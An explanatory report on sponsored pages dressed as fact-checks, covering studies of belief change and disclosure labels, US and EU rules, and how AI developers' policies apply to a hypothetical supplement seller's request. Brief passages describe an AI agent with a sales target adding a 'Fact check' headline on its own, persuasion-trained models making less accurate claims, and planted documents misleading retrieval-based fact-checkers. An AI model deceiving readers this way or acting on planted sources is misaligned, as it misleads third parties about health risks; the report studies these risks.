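| Study | What the researchers added | Change in belief | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccari and colleagues | BBC News's name on a message | 0.2 of 4 points | 5% |
| Kuru and Zhang | Formal tone and invented statistics | 0.09 of 1 point | 9% |
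| van Erkel and colleagues | A fact-check with official figures | 1.3 of 4 points | 32% |
| van Erkel and colleagues | The broadcaster's name in place of an unknown one | 0.03 of 4 points | under 1% |
| Four-country study cited by Maldita.es | A debunking | 0.59 of 4 points | 15% |
| Horvath and colleagues | A nuanced fact-check of a causal claim | 0.19 to 0.30 of 4 points | 5–8% |
| Lee and colleagues | A warning from a partisan checker | about 1 of 6 points | 16–17% |

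Borrowed authority moved belief by 5 to 9% of the scale. A verdict with reasons moved it by 5 to 32%, and whose name was on the verdict made little difference. If looking like a fact-check raised belief in the Noctara article as much as the BBC's name raised belief in a WhatsApp message, the effect among 10,000 readers would equal 2,000 people moving one step towards believing it.

The harm depends on what the step leads to. Most of the 2,000 will do nothing differently. The main concern is those who take the pills every night and would otherwise have asked a doctor about stopping. People also don't always act on what they say they believe. Carson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 8,235 people about a false claim from Australia's 2022 election and found that a third would probably still engage with the post despite trusting a fact-check that called it false.

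### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have laid out paid or false content as a fact-check and compared it with the same content in another format. The case against Noctara's format is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of research, one showing that authority cues make false messages more believable and the other that honest fact-checks change minds almost regardless of who issues them. It seems reasonable to conclude that a misleading page is more persuasive when it looks like a fact-check, but this inference could fail in several ways.

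*Fighting lies with facts or humor* (2022) compared regular fact-checks with satirical ones among 849 people and found them equally effective against false information about crime rates. This suggests that a fact-check's reasons probably persuade people more than its authoritative look does.

Layout can still change what readers think of the checker. *Beyond Belief Correction* compared a classic fact-check with a "truth sandwich", which states the facts before and after the false claim. Readers of the sandwich were more likely to think that the checker meant to inform rather than manipulate them. That impression would be useful to an advertiser even if the layout did not increase belief in the claim.

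Participants in the partisan study accepted verdicts from a checker they knew to be biased, but readers may be harsher on a company that checks claims about a product it sells. This would protect them only if they noticed the company's involvement, and most readers of paid articles do not.

Readers' starting beliefs differ too. Many of the experiments corrected a false claim that people had just read or already believed, so belief had plenty of room to fall. Noctara's article tries to dispel a worry about dependence that some readers will first encounter in its headline, and it could even make those readers more concerned.

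Trust in fact-checking as a whole also matters. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 30%. Each extra point on a scale of trust in fact-checkers made the labels 22% more effective. If imitation fact-checks draw on the same trust, they should work best on people who trust fact-checkers most.

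The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on the period considered. The British election effects disappeared within about two weeks, but an advertiser may need the effect to last only the few minutes between the article and the purchase. People who see the same verdict repeatedly may also believe it more than a single exposure suggests.

None of these studies covers readers who see Noctara's verdict in a chatbot's answer, which drops the page's layout but may keep the word "False". Separate experiments test whether AI models favour pages with this look.

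Researchers could test the effect of the format directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would write Noctara's article once as a fact-check and once as an ordinary sponsored feature, with the same studies and conclusion, and prepare each version with and without the missing trial. Four groups would each read one version, then say how likely they think dependence is and whether they would buy the product. The experiment would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. The total, roughly 1,600, is fewer than Vaccari and colleagues recruited. If the missing trial changed answers much more than the format did, an AI model asked to write such a page would do more good by including the trial than by changing the headline.

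## Labelling paid articles that look like journalism

Readers can discount Noctara's article only if its disclosure label works, and a label can fail in three ways. Readers may not see it, they may see it but misunderstand it, or they may understand that the article is an advertisement and still accept its claims. Better label design helps mostly with the first two failures.

### How many readers recognise the advertisement

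Advertising researchers Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans ran two experiments on whether readers recognise paid articles as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. In the first, 242 people read a web page with two stories, one of which was a native advertisement quoting an executive of a fictitious company. The researchers varied the wording and position of its label across twelve versions. Only 17 people, or 7%, identified the story as advertising. In the second, the researchers tracked readers' eyes, and 17% did.

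The earlier figure of fewer than one in ten comes from *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (2018), in which Amazeen and Wojdynski tested a representative sample of 800 American adults. They placed a real 515-word Bank of America advertisement about smartphones and online banking on a page from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* or Vox. Of the 738 people who saw it with a label, 9% recognised it as advertising.

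Hyman and Franklyn got higher figures in *Going Native*, which used 16 native advertisements, 5 ordinary ones and 8 pieces of news or editorial content from several platforms. On average, 37% of respondents thought the native advertisements were paid content, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Modest changes to the labels raised the figure for native advertisements considerably, but it stayed well below the figure for ordinary ones.

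Part of the gap between 9% and 37% probably comes from how researchers ask. Amazeen and Wojdynski asked whether the page contained any advertising, then asked those who said yes where they had seen it and how they knew. Nearly half said yes, but few pointed to the article. Amazeen and Wojdynski concede that some people may have taken "advertising" to mean only banners. Asking directly whether an item is an advertisement can instead overstate recognition, because people can guess. In *Adolescents' perceptions of the credibility of informational content*, a 2024 study of texts about fitness and dietary supplements, 82% of boys and 85% of girls recognised a native advertisement, but 36% of boys and 47% of girls also said that a text with no advertising was an ad.

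The absolute figures are therefore rough. Comparisons between labels within one experiment are more reliable, since everyone in it answers the same question. In a 2026 experiment with 3,149 adolescents (*Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*), 80% recognised social media advertisements with a full disclosure, 69% with a partial one and 65% with none. The partial disclosure technically reveals the payment, but it raised recognition by only 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the full one.

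### Wording, size, logo and position

Amazeen and Wojdynski varied three features of the label at once, so they could estimate what each one adds. The shares of readers who recognised the advertisement were:

| Feature | Weaker version | Recognised | Stronger version | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% | "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Size and contrast | Small, light grey text on white | 5.5% | Larger text in a red box | 11.0% |
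| Bank's logo beside the label | No | 6.6% | Yes | 10.5% |

The logo's effect was only marginally significant. An earlier study by Wojdynski found that a logo helps recognition but also leads some readers to mistake the label for a banner advertisement.

A third wording, "sponsored content", scored 9.8%, not far below "paid advertisement from", so most of the gain came from dropping the vague "partner content". Wojdynski and Evans similarly found that readers were seven times more likely to identify the article as advertising when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used terms like "brand voice" or "presented by". A few other experiments have found no effect of clearer language, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But no result here favours the vague terms, and publishers have no good reason to choose them unless they want fewer readers to notice that the article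 is advertising.

The strongest wording also named the bank, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the word "advertisement" from the effect of the sponsor's name. Most Americans know what Bank of America sells, but a reader who has never heard of Noctara learns little from its name. A label for a lesser-known company should probably also say what the company sells.

Choosing the best option for every feature of a label is well worthwhile, but most readers would still miss the advertisement. If the three effects multiply as they do in Amazeen and Wojdynski's statistical model, roughly one reader in five would recognise the advertisement with the best combination, compared with about one in fifty with the worst.

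The fourth choice is where to put the label. In Wojdynski and Evans's eye-tracking study, 90% of readers looked at a label in the middle of the page, compared with 60% at the bottom and 40% at the top. Readers in both of their experiments were also more likely to recognise the article as advertising when the label was in the middle. Perhaps people skip the strip above a headline because it usually holds menus and dates, whereas a label in the middle interrupts the text.

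People see a label in the middle of an article only after they have read half of it, too late to help them decide whether to open it. A publisher can easily use two labels, one at the headline for people deciding whether to read and another in the text for people who missed the first.

### Labels that readers do not see

Phones worsen the problem already visible in Wojdynski and Evans's figures for the top of the page. *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era* (Amazeen, 2021) randomly assigned 82 students in a laboratory to read an article on a phone or a desktop computer. On the phone, 5% recognised the advertising, compared with 23% on the computer. Both figures include students who saw an unpaid version of the article, so the rates among those who saw the advertisement were somewhat higher.

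Amazeen also told some of the students to read carefully to the end because questions would follow, and told the others to read only for as long as the article kept their interest. Recognition was 28% among the careful readers and 8% among the casual ones. Careful readers on phones did no better than casual readers on computers. These figures are imprecise because there were so few students, but they suggest that labels work less well in everyday reading than in experiments where people sit at a computer and expect questions. Most people who come across Noctara's article on a phone will read it casually.

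The clearest demonstration of an unseen label comes from social media. In 2020 Twitter began to put a line of small grey text, "state-affiliated media", under the names of accounts such as Chinese state newspapers. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tested the tags on 2,555 Americans in May 2022. Each participant rated the accuracy of 16 tweets. Six of these came from *Global Times*, a Chinese state outlet that hardly anyone in the sample knew. (About 13% said they had heard of it, and 12% said they had heard of an outlet that the researchers had made up.)

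Some participants saw the *Global Times* tweets with one of three tags, naming China, Serbia or no country. Others saw a fact-check label on the false tweets, and a control group saw no labels. On a scale from 1 to 4, the control group's belief in the false tweets averaged 1.92. With the three tags the averages were 1.99, 1.98 and 1.92, so the tags did not reduce belief. With the fact-check label the average was 1.73.

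Between 15% and 31% of the people shown a tag could correctly report it afterwards, and 11% of the control group reported a tag that was not there. Participants had read the tweets, since 84% could pick out one they had seen, but most overlooked the grey text of the tag. The fact-check label was larger, blue and directly below the tweet, and about half of the people shown it remembered it.

Two earlier studies found that state-media tags reduce belief, but both used more visible versions, such as a red alert symbol or text laid over a video. Betzer and colleagues tested the design that Twitter used. When a company announces that it labels state media or sponsored content, its label may therefore have a much smaller effect than research on labels in general suggests.

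The fact-check label differed from the tags in size and meaning. It marked the tweet as false, while a tag named only the source and left readers to decide what that implied. The experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed.

### Labels that readers misunderstand

Fortune (2014) reports a survey in which the content-marketing company Contently asked 542 people what "Sponsored Content" means. Half thought a sponsor had paid for the article and influenced it, while one in five thought an editorial team had produced it and the sponsor's money had only made it possible. Publishers were more confident that readers understood. Lewis DVorkin, who ran the sponsored BrandVoice programme at *Forbes*, had said that readers "get the drill."

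Another survey found the same misunderstanding when people had an article in front of them. Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed 598 internet users a blog with a paid article labelled "sponsored content", and 27% thought a reporter or an editor had written it (as cited in Sahni and Nair, 2016, *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*).

A warning label can make some readers trust a post more. In the Twitter experiment, a third of participants said beforehand that they had a moderate amount or a great deal of trust in state-affiliated media. Among them, the tags naming China and Serbia raised the rated accuracy of false tweets by about 0.12 points. Betzer and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. The effect is plausible, though, because readers who associate "state media" with the BBC or another national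 broadcaster may find the tag reassuring.

A sponsor's name could also be misread. A reader who knows Noctara as a long-established brand may take "Presented by Noctara" as a sign of expertise. A larger label would not correct this mistake and might lead more readers to make it. The label has to use words that mean the same thing to everyone, and "advertisement" probably comes closest.

### Labels that readers understand but do not apply

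Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions* describes how researchers there tested the last failure with a paid article from the oil company ExxonMobil. The article, "The Future of Energy", ran on the *New York Times* website in 2018 and described the company's green energy projects, including one to mass-produce biofuel from algae. The researchers showed 1,045 Americans social media posts featuring the advertisement, with or without a disclosure. Some participants first read a message from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, intended to prepare them for misleading persuasion, a technique psychologists call inoculation or pre-bunking.

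The advertisement changed people's beliefs. The disclosures helped people recognise it as advertising, but Amazeen, who led the study, told the University of Cambridge that the disclosures did not help people see that the material was biased and misleading. The message from Guterres worked much better, making people less likely to agree with the advertisement's misleading claims, though Boston University notes that it did not remove the effect entirely.

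Forewarning had less encouraging results in an earlier experiment. Amazeen and Muddiman (2017), in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, showed people a paid article about the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's with the label "Sponsored Content". Some first saw a notice explaining that publishers carry content that others pay for. These readers were more likely to say that the page contained advertising (40%, against 25% of the others), but some of them described banners that did not exist. The notice did not affect how persuasive they thought the article was meant to be, or whether they intended to buy the company's products.

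The ice cream notice explained a format, while the ExxonMobil study's message was meant to prepare people for misleading persuasion about the advertisement's subject. This may be why only the ExxonMobil message protected people, although the studies also measured different things (purchase intentions in one, beliefs in the other) and used very different topics. If this explanation is right, a label reading "this is an advertisement" will help Noctara's readers less than one explaining what to watch for in an advertisement about the safety of the advertiser's own products.

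A clearly labelled advertisement can still hold readers' attention. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the news site Politico carried an interactive graphic, "10 inconvenient truths about the Clinton Foundation", that looked like journalism. The label at the top described it as "sponsor-created content" and as a paid advertisement for, and created by, Donald J. Trump. Boston University's *In the Fake News Era, Native Ads Are Muddying the Waters* reports that readers in the key swing states spent an average of four minutes on it. The business development director of Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that helped target the campaign's advertisements, called it the firm's most successful item. Nobody measured what readers believed afterwards, so the case does not show whether the label affected their beliefs. The *Guardian* reported that Politico's own sponsored-content team had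 produced the graphic, so the label's account of who created it was at best incomplete.

### Whether misrecognition does any harm

Sahni and Nair, marketing professors at Stanford, disagree that native advertising tricks people. Most of the evidence that it does comes from asking people what they noticed. They argue that regulators should look at what people do, because an advertisement deceives someone only if that person would have acted differently with better information.

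They tested this on the restaurant-search app Zomato in 2014, with 265,975 users and 622 advertising restaurants. Some users saw paid listings with no label, some with an ordinary label ("Ad" or "Sponsored"), and some with the label and a bold yellow highlight. Users who saw an ordinary label should behave like those who saw no label if ordinary labels leave people deceived, and like those who saw the highlight if ordinary labels work.

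Advertising raised calls to a restaurant by 67%. Users called about as often when the advertisement had an ordinary label as when the label was highlighted, but less often when there was no label, which suggests that knowing a restaurant had advertised made it more attractive. Most of the extra calls came from people who saw the advertisement, kept searching, and later called from the restaurant's unpaid listing.

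This is strong evidence about restaurant listings but, as Sahni and Nair warn, much weaker evidence about paid articles. People mostly learn from a listing that a restaurant exists, and they can look at the menu, read reviews and compare it with its neighbours. Noctara's article makes a claim about medical evidence, and readers don't see competing articles next to it. They could also be deceived without buying anything, for example if the article leads them not to ask a doctor about stopping.

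Another argument against strict labels is that publishers lose credibility with readers who recognise the advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski found that readers who recognised the Bank of America advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who did not. They also felt colder towards advertising as a whole, rating it 34 against 46 on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Readers who missed the label thought no worse of the publisher than people who saw an ordinary article with a banner. In the ice cream experiment, recognising the advertisement damaged readers' attitudes towards an unknown website more than towards *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. A regional news site may fall somewhere between them.

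The size of the loss is uncertain because people were randomly assigned a label, but whether they recognised the advertisement was not random. Only about 66 people recognised it. They tended to be younger and better educated, and may already have been more critical of news publishers. They also felt warmer towards journalism in general than the other readers did (60 degrees against 51), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clear labels damage trust in news as a whole.

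Still, publishers seem to believe that clear labels cost them money. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some have toned down their labels after advertisers complained that readers could spot them too easily. *Native Advertising in Online News*, by Aribarg and Schwartz, reports that native advertisements earn more clicks than display advertisements, such as banners, in the same position on a news page. But display advertisements drew more visual attention, left people better able to recognise the brand, and did less harm to the website's trustworthiness. The experiments included eye-tracking and, according to NicheHunt's *Native Ads Resulting in Higher Brand Recognition and Click-through Rate, Study Finds*, a field test with a business-news publisher that had more than 125,000 newsletter subscribers.

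Public Citizen's *Study Finds Consumers Have Harder Time Avoiding Native Ads*, an earlier summary of the same research, reports that more prominent disclosures improved brand recognition even among people who did not click. Disclosure is therefore less risky for a sponsor that wants people to remember its name than for one that wants readers to mistake its argument for independent reporting.

An honest sponsor may lose some credibility it deserves, because the label is the same for fair and slanted paid articles. To counter this, the sponsor can include the evidence against its own position, so that a suspicious reader who checks will find nothing missing.

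### What the law requires

In the United States the main rule is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in a way that would matter to their choices. The FTC's 2015 policy on deceptively formatted advertisements explains how that rule applies to advertisements that look like articles, videos or search results. The policy allows the format as long as people can identify the advertising as advertising. If the format hides that it is advertising, the advertiser has to add a disclosure.

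In a passage that Sahni and Nair quote, the FTC says that disclosure must be prominent and unambiguous enough to "change the apparent meaning of the claims". Read literally, this means a label fails if readers notice it but still take the article as independent reporting. Few of the labels in the experiments would meet that standard.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the industry's main trade group in America, objected that the FTC's guidance on wording was too prescriptive because no compelling evidence favoured some terms over others. The experiments partly support this objection. "Sponsored content" did nearly as well as "paid advertisement from" in Amazeen and Wojdynski's study, and "Ad" and "Sponsored" did equally well on Zomato. But vague terms such as "partner content" and "presented by" did much worse, and a rule on wording would mainly affect those terms.

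In 2017 FTC staff published their own laboratory study, *Blurred Lines*, in which 48 people looked at search results and native advertisements with either their original labels or clearer ones. The clearer labels helped people recognise the advertising, though some still missed it. The sample is too small to give precise percentages, but its results agree with those of the larger studies.

The European Union deals with paid articles more directly. An annex to its 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Item 11 covers using editorial content in the media to promote a product when a trader has paid for the promotion and has not made this clear in the content or through images or sounds that consumers can easily identify. Because the practice is on the list, an authority does not have to show that it affected anyone's decision.

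The directive does not require particular wording, but national laws can. A free newspaper in Stuttgart, Germany, marked paid articles "sponsored by", although the state's press law required the word *Anzeige* ("advertisement"). The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that the directive did not prevent such a requirement, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice later ruled that "sponsored by" was not enough.

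Both sets of rules concern the sale of goods and services, so neither would cover a campaign advertisement like the one on Politico. Voters have to rely on election law and the publisher's own standards.

### "Presented by Noctara"

Noctara's label would probably do badly at each point where labels can fail. Wojdynski and Evans found its wording, "presented by", to be among the weakest, and it sits at the top of the page, where the fewest readers looked. Those who do see it may conclude that Noctara only funded the article, a misunderstanding that FTC staff warn about. The label also does not mention that Noctara sells the products whose safety the article defends.

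If "Presented by Noctara" works as well as "partner content" did in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, about 340 of the 10,000 readers imagined earlier would recognise the article as advertising. "Paid advertisement from Noctara" would raise that to about 1,200, and adding a contrasting box and a logo would raise it to nearly 2,000. These are rough estimates because the readers, subject and page would differ from those in the experiment, but the newspaper could make the change in a few minutes.

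More than 8,000 readers would still take the article for journalism, and some of the others would recognise it as an advertisement but still believe its verdict. The newspaper could help the second group by putting a sentence next to the word "False", such as "Noctara sells sleep supplements and chose the studies in this article." Researchers have not tested that sentence. It follows the lesson of the ExxonMobil experiment by giving readers a reason to doubt the claim where they read it. A label saying that an AI model wrote the article would not disclose the problem, which is Noctara's interest in the verdict.

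The headline is harder to deal with. "Fact check" leads readers to expect an independent investigation, and a label reading "advertisement" contradicts it a line later. Readers who notice both have to decide which to believe. As the FTC said in the restaurant-column case, a caption cannot always correct a misleading impression. The newspaper could avoid the contradiction by refusing to run paid articles as fact-checks and asking Noctara for an ordinary headline.

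## Deciding what an AI model should write on request

Even the best label would leave most readers unaware that Noctara's article is an advertisement, so it matters a great deal what the model drafting it agrees to write.

A rule against writing persuasion would be far too broad. People ask AI models for cover letters, charity appeals and legal arguments, whose readers know that the writer wants something. Readers of a sham fact-check don't know that. A model can decide most cases by asking whether the page would still serve its purpose if every reader knew who had paid for it and what evidence it left out. A company's reply to a rumour would still serve its purpose, but a sham fact-check would not.

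### Five requests, from an honest check to a forgery

A model asked for persuasion in the format of a fact-check can write it as asked, write an openly partisan piece instead, agree only if the page includes the sponsor's name and the evidence it would otherwise omit, or decline. The right response depends on what the user can fairly want and what false beliefs the page would give readers.

| Request | What the user may fairly want | What readers may wrongly believe | Default response |
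|---|---|---|---|
| A real check of a claim | An answer, or an honest article | That somebody searched harder than they did | Write it, after looking for evidence on both sides |
| A company's rebuttal under its own name | To answer an accusation | Little, if the facts are right | Write it as open advocacy |
| A page with a neutral verdict that names its sponsor | To reassure customers | That an independent checker reached the verdict | Recast it as a company statement, or insist on the sponsor in the text and the omitted evidence |
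| The same page with the sponsor hidden | Rarely anything that requires hiding | That nobody behind the page gains from the verdict | Decline to hide the sponsor and offer an open version |
| A page posing as a named fact-checker | Almost nothing, outside parody and teaching | That a checker they trust reached the verdict | Decline |

Suppose a reporter asks a model to write a fact-check on whether sleep supplements cause dependence. The model should search for contrary evidence, or tell the reporter that the draft uses only the sources they provided. A model that refused to write any fact-checks would mostly hurt fact-checkers.

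A company rebuttal headlined "Noctara answers: do our supplements cause dependence?" can argue one side, as a lawyer does, because readers can see whose side it is on. Companies face false accusations, and a model that refused to help would leave them worse equipped than their accusers. The rebuttal has less room to be one-sided about safety, because an omission can mislead people about a risk to their health, and the FTC counts misleading omissions as deception.

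Noctara's actual request, for a neutral verdict with the sponsor named, is the hardest to judge. Noctara can argue that its facts are true, that "Presented by Noctara" shows where the page came from, and that adults can allow for a company's interest. But this depends on readers noticing and understanding the label, and few do. The newspaper adds the label after the model has finished, so the model can't solve this by asking for a better one. It can put the disclosure in the article itself, in a sentence such as "Noctara, which sells sleep supplements, reviewed these trials," which is more likely to survive a new page layout. Better still, it can drop "Fact check" from the headline, which makes the page an ordinary company rebuttal.

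If Noctara will accept only one change, adding the missing trial is probably the one to insist on, because the reasons in a fact-check changed people's beliefs far more than the name at the top did.

People often have good reasons to write without giving their names. Ghostwriters do it for a living, and an employee who exposes a fraud may need to stay anonymous. Neither needs readers to believe that an independent checker has cleared a product when its seller paid for the article. Requests for such articles seldom mention hiding the seller. More often, the model has been told in its instructions that it works for Noctara, and the brief for the article leaves the company out. The model can name Noctara by default and explain why. If the client then asks it to remove the name, the client clearly intends to hide the connection, and the model can decline.

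A page that carries Full Fact's name or logo without its consent deceives readers and damages Full Fact, which gets blamed for the page's errors. A few people have legitimate uses for an imitation. A teacher may want a fake fact-check for a lesson, and a researcher may want a misleading version of Noctara's article to compare with an honest one. An invented name works as well as a real one for both. The teacher's copy can include the word "specimen" in its text, and the researcher can tell participants the truth afterwards.

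### What developers' rules settle

OpenAI has one set of rules for its customers and another for its models. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from using its services for deceit, fraud or impersonation, which rules out posing as a fact-checker. Its rules for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on websites for a user, also forbid false reviews and testimonials.

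A ban on impersonation protects only real organisations. War on Fakes impersonated nobody, and the made-up "EuroFacts" persuaded readers about as well as their national broadcasters did. A client who invents a "Sleep Evidence Institute" therefore gets most of the benefit of impersonating Full Fact, but only the broader ban on deceit covers the request.

The ban on deceit also applies to hiding a sponsor, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, probably forbids this too. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the version of 29 October 2026 puts more emphasis than the previous one on preventing violations of the law in its highest-level rules, which no customer can override. Hiding the payment would break the EU and US rules on paid articles, so a model has grounds to refuse.

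No such rule settles Noctara's request when the article names the company. The usage policies do not mention sponsors or borrowed formats. In the previous Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) let models write most persuasion on request, including one-sided arguments. It forbade models from steering users by omitting relevant facts or viewpoints, but only in pursuit of the models' own agenda. That rule stopped a model from hiding the trial from Noctara for the model's own reasons, but not from hiding it from readers at Noctara's request. OpenAI also explained that rules for models cannot easily deal with misuse such as scams, because the harm depends on how people use the text afterwards. The harm from Noctara's article also depends on its use, since it would mislead fewer people on the company's website than in a newspaper.

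The new version gives models slightly more guidance. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Minimising harm, one of the five values, includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes a passage asking models to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but to leave the decision to the user. A model could therefore tell Noctara about the missing trial and warn that a journalist may find it.

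If Noctara hears the warning and still wants the trial left out, it is less clear what the model should do. OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Readers are not in it, and only the rules on harm protect them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases, and Noctara's request is a difficult case.

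Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, protects readers more explicitly. It does not count persuasive writing that a user requests as lying by Claude. But its standards for a good professional include not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf, and Noctara's readers are third parties. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Anthropic's approach gives a model firmer grounds for insisting on the trial, but probably makes its decisions less predictable.

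The two companies also differ on politics. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a model to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce campaign messages at scale, such as posts and emails, even if a human reviews them. The page also bans fake endorsements and testimonials. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the company's restrictions to political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Its *An update on our election safeguards* rules out deceptive political campaigns, but the company's tests treat creating campaign content as a legitimate request.

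OpenAI's rule against scaled campaign messaging would prohibit the Conservative Party's factcheckUK posts whatever name the account used. Anthropic's approach would prohibit them because of the false name, but allow the same rebuttals under the party's own name. OpenAI's rule is easier to apply because nobody has to judge whether a message deceives. But it also blocks honest campaign material, and it doesn't cover Noctara, which is selling pills rather than seeking votes.

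Models do not always follow these rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) measured the gap in 16 older models from six developers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better on avoiding judgemental refusals, which suggests that training a model to be accommodating can make it too willing to help persuaders.

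Anthropic tested two of its models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 99.8%, or about one mistake in 600 requests. These results are good, but Anthropic sorted the requests into harmful and legitimate beforehand. A request like Noctara's is partly legitimate and fits neither group, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle it.

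### Fact-heavy persuasion that nobody asked for

A client can get something that looks like a fact-check without asking for one. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with AI models about politics. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The most effective prompt told a model to persuade with facts and evidence, which raised its persuasiveness by up to 27%. Training models to persuade raised it by up to 51%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less.

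The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A client who asks only for "the most convincing article possible" may therefore receive a calm-sounding page full of statistics, some of them wrong. That page already has most of the features of a fact-check, and the client may publish it in good faith. An AI agent with a sales target and access to a company's website could add the headline "Fact check" itself.

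Conversations about politics differ from articles about supplements, so the percentages may not carry over. In both settings, a model should open the source of each figure before using it. It should not make its writing look like an independent fact-check for a client who has a stake in the answer, even when the client lets it choose the format.

### When the model gives the verdict itself

People also ask chatbots whether a claim is true. The usual reply restates the claim, gives some evidence and ends with a conclusion, so the chatbot is writing its own fact-check. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues tested how such verdicts affect readers. They showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw checks written by people, and some saw checks by ChatGPT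 3.5, either automatically or after clicking a button.

Checks written by people improved discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's checks did not improve it, although the model flagged 18 of the 20 false headlines. Discernment fell by 4.5 points when the checks appeared automatically and by 0.3 points when readers could choose to see them, and both changes could easily be due to chance.

ChatGPT's fact-checks probably helped readers less than human ones because the model did well mainly on false headlines, where readers had little to gain. Human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by almost 16 points and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, called 4 of them false and was unsure about the other 13. Distrust of AI may also explain part of the gap, because participants knew that ChatGPT had written its checks, while nobody told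 readers of the human checks who had written them.

The balanced set of headlines made a "false" verdict look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims people ask about are false. A checker with ChatGPT 3.5's error rates would flag 90 of the false claims but also 180 of the 900 true ones, so two-thirds of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of true claims, one in six of its "false" verdicts would still be wrong. Developers who want to know how far users can rely on a model's verdicts therefore have to test it on the mix of claims users ask about.

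Current models are far better than ChatGPT 3.5, and with a search tool they can look up recent events that were not in the older model's training data. Searching brings another risk. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* that fact-checking systems that rely on retrieved documents can reach misleading conclusions if somebody has planted documents among the sources. Noctara's article could have a similar effect if a model retrieves it as evidence about dependence, even if nobody planted it for that purpose.

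A model should give a verdict when the claim is specific enough to be true or false and the model has looked for evidence on both sides. If all the evidence comes from a party that gains from the answer, the model should describe the evidence and name the party but give no verdict. A model that writes "Fact check: False" from memory presents a claim as checked when it hasn't checked it, much as Noctara does, though without Noctara's motive. Excessive caution also misleads people. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec warns against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, and a model asked whether the Earth is flat should simply answer no.

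How a model words its doubt also matters. ChatGPT's unsure replies in the experiment often began with "It is possible that", and belief in the false headlines rose by 9 points among people who saw those replies. This result rests on only two headlines, but a plausible explanation is that readers can easily take "possible" as partial confirmation. A clearer reply is "I found no report of this event", followed by where the model looked. When the evidence is mixed, the model can describe what each side shows. If someone asks about sleep supplements, it might answer that most trials found no withdrawal symptoms, that one did, and that anyone who takes them every night should ask a doctor or pharmacist before stopping.

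DeVerna and colleagues tried prompts that forced ChatGPT to answer only "true" or "false", but its overall accuracy did not improve.

### Answering Noctara

Suppose Noctara sends the model its headline, its verdict and a list of favourable studies. If the model can search, it should look for other trials before writing, and it will probably find the one that reported withdrawal effects. It can then send Noctara a draft headed "What the research shows about sleep supplements and dependence", which names Noctara as the seller in the first paragraph, includes the trial and concludes that most studies found no dependence. It should explain the changes in a sentence or two, so that Noctara knows about them before publication.

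If the model cannot search, it can ask whether the list of studies is complete. It can also write "the studies that Noctara selected found no withdrawal effects" instead of "False", because the longer wording is true even if the list leaves out other studies.

Noctara may accept the new headline but still want the trial removed. If the claim were about taste or packaging, the model could reasonably agree and write a one-sided company statement. But the claim is about withdrawal symptoms, and some readers will use the answer to decide whether to stop taking the pills without seeing a doctor. The model should therefore decline to write the piece without the trial, even as a statement under Noctara's own name, and tell Noctara why.

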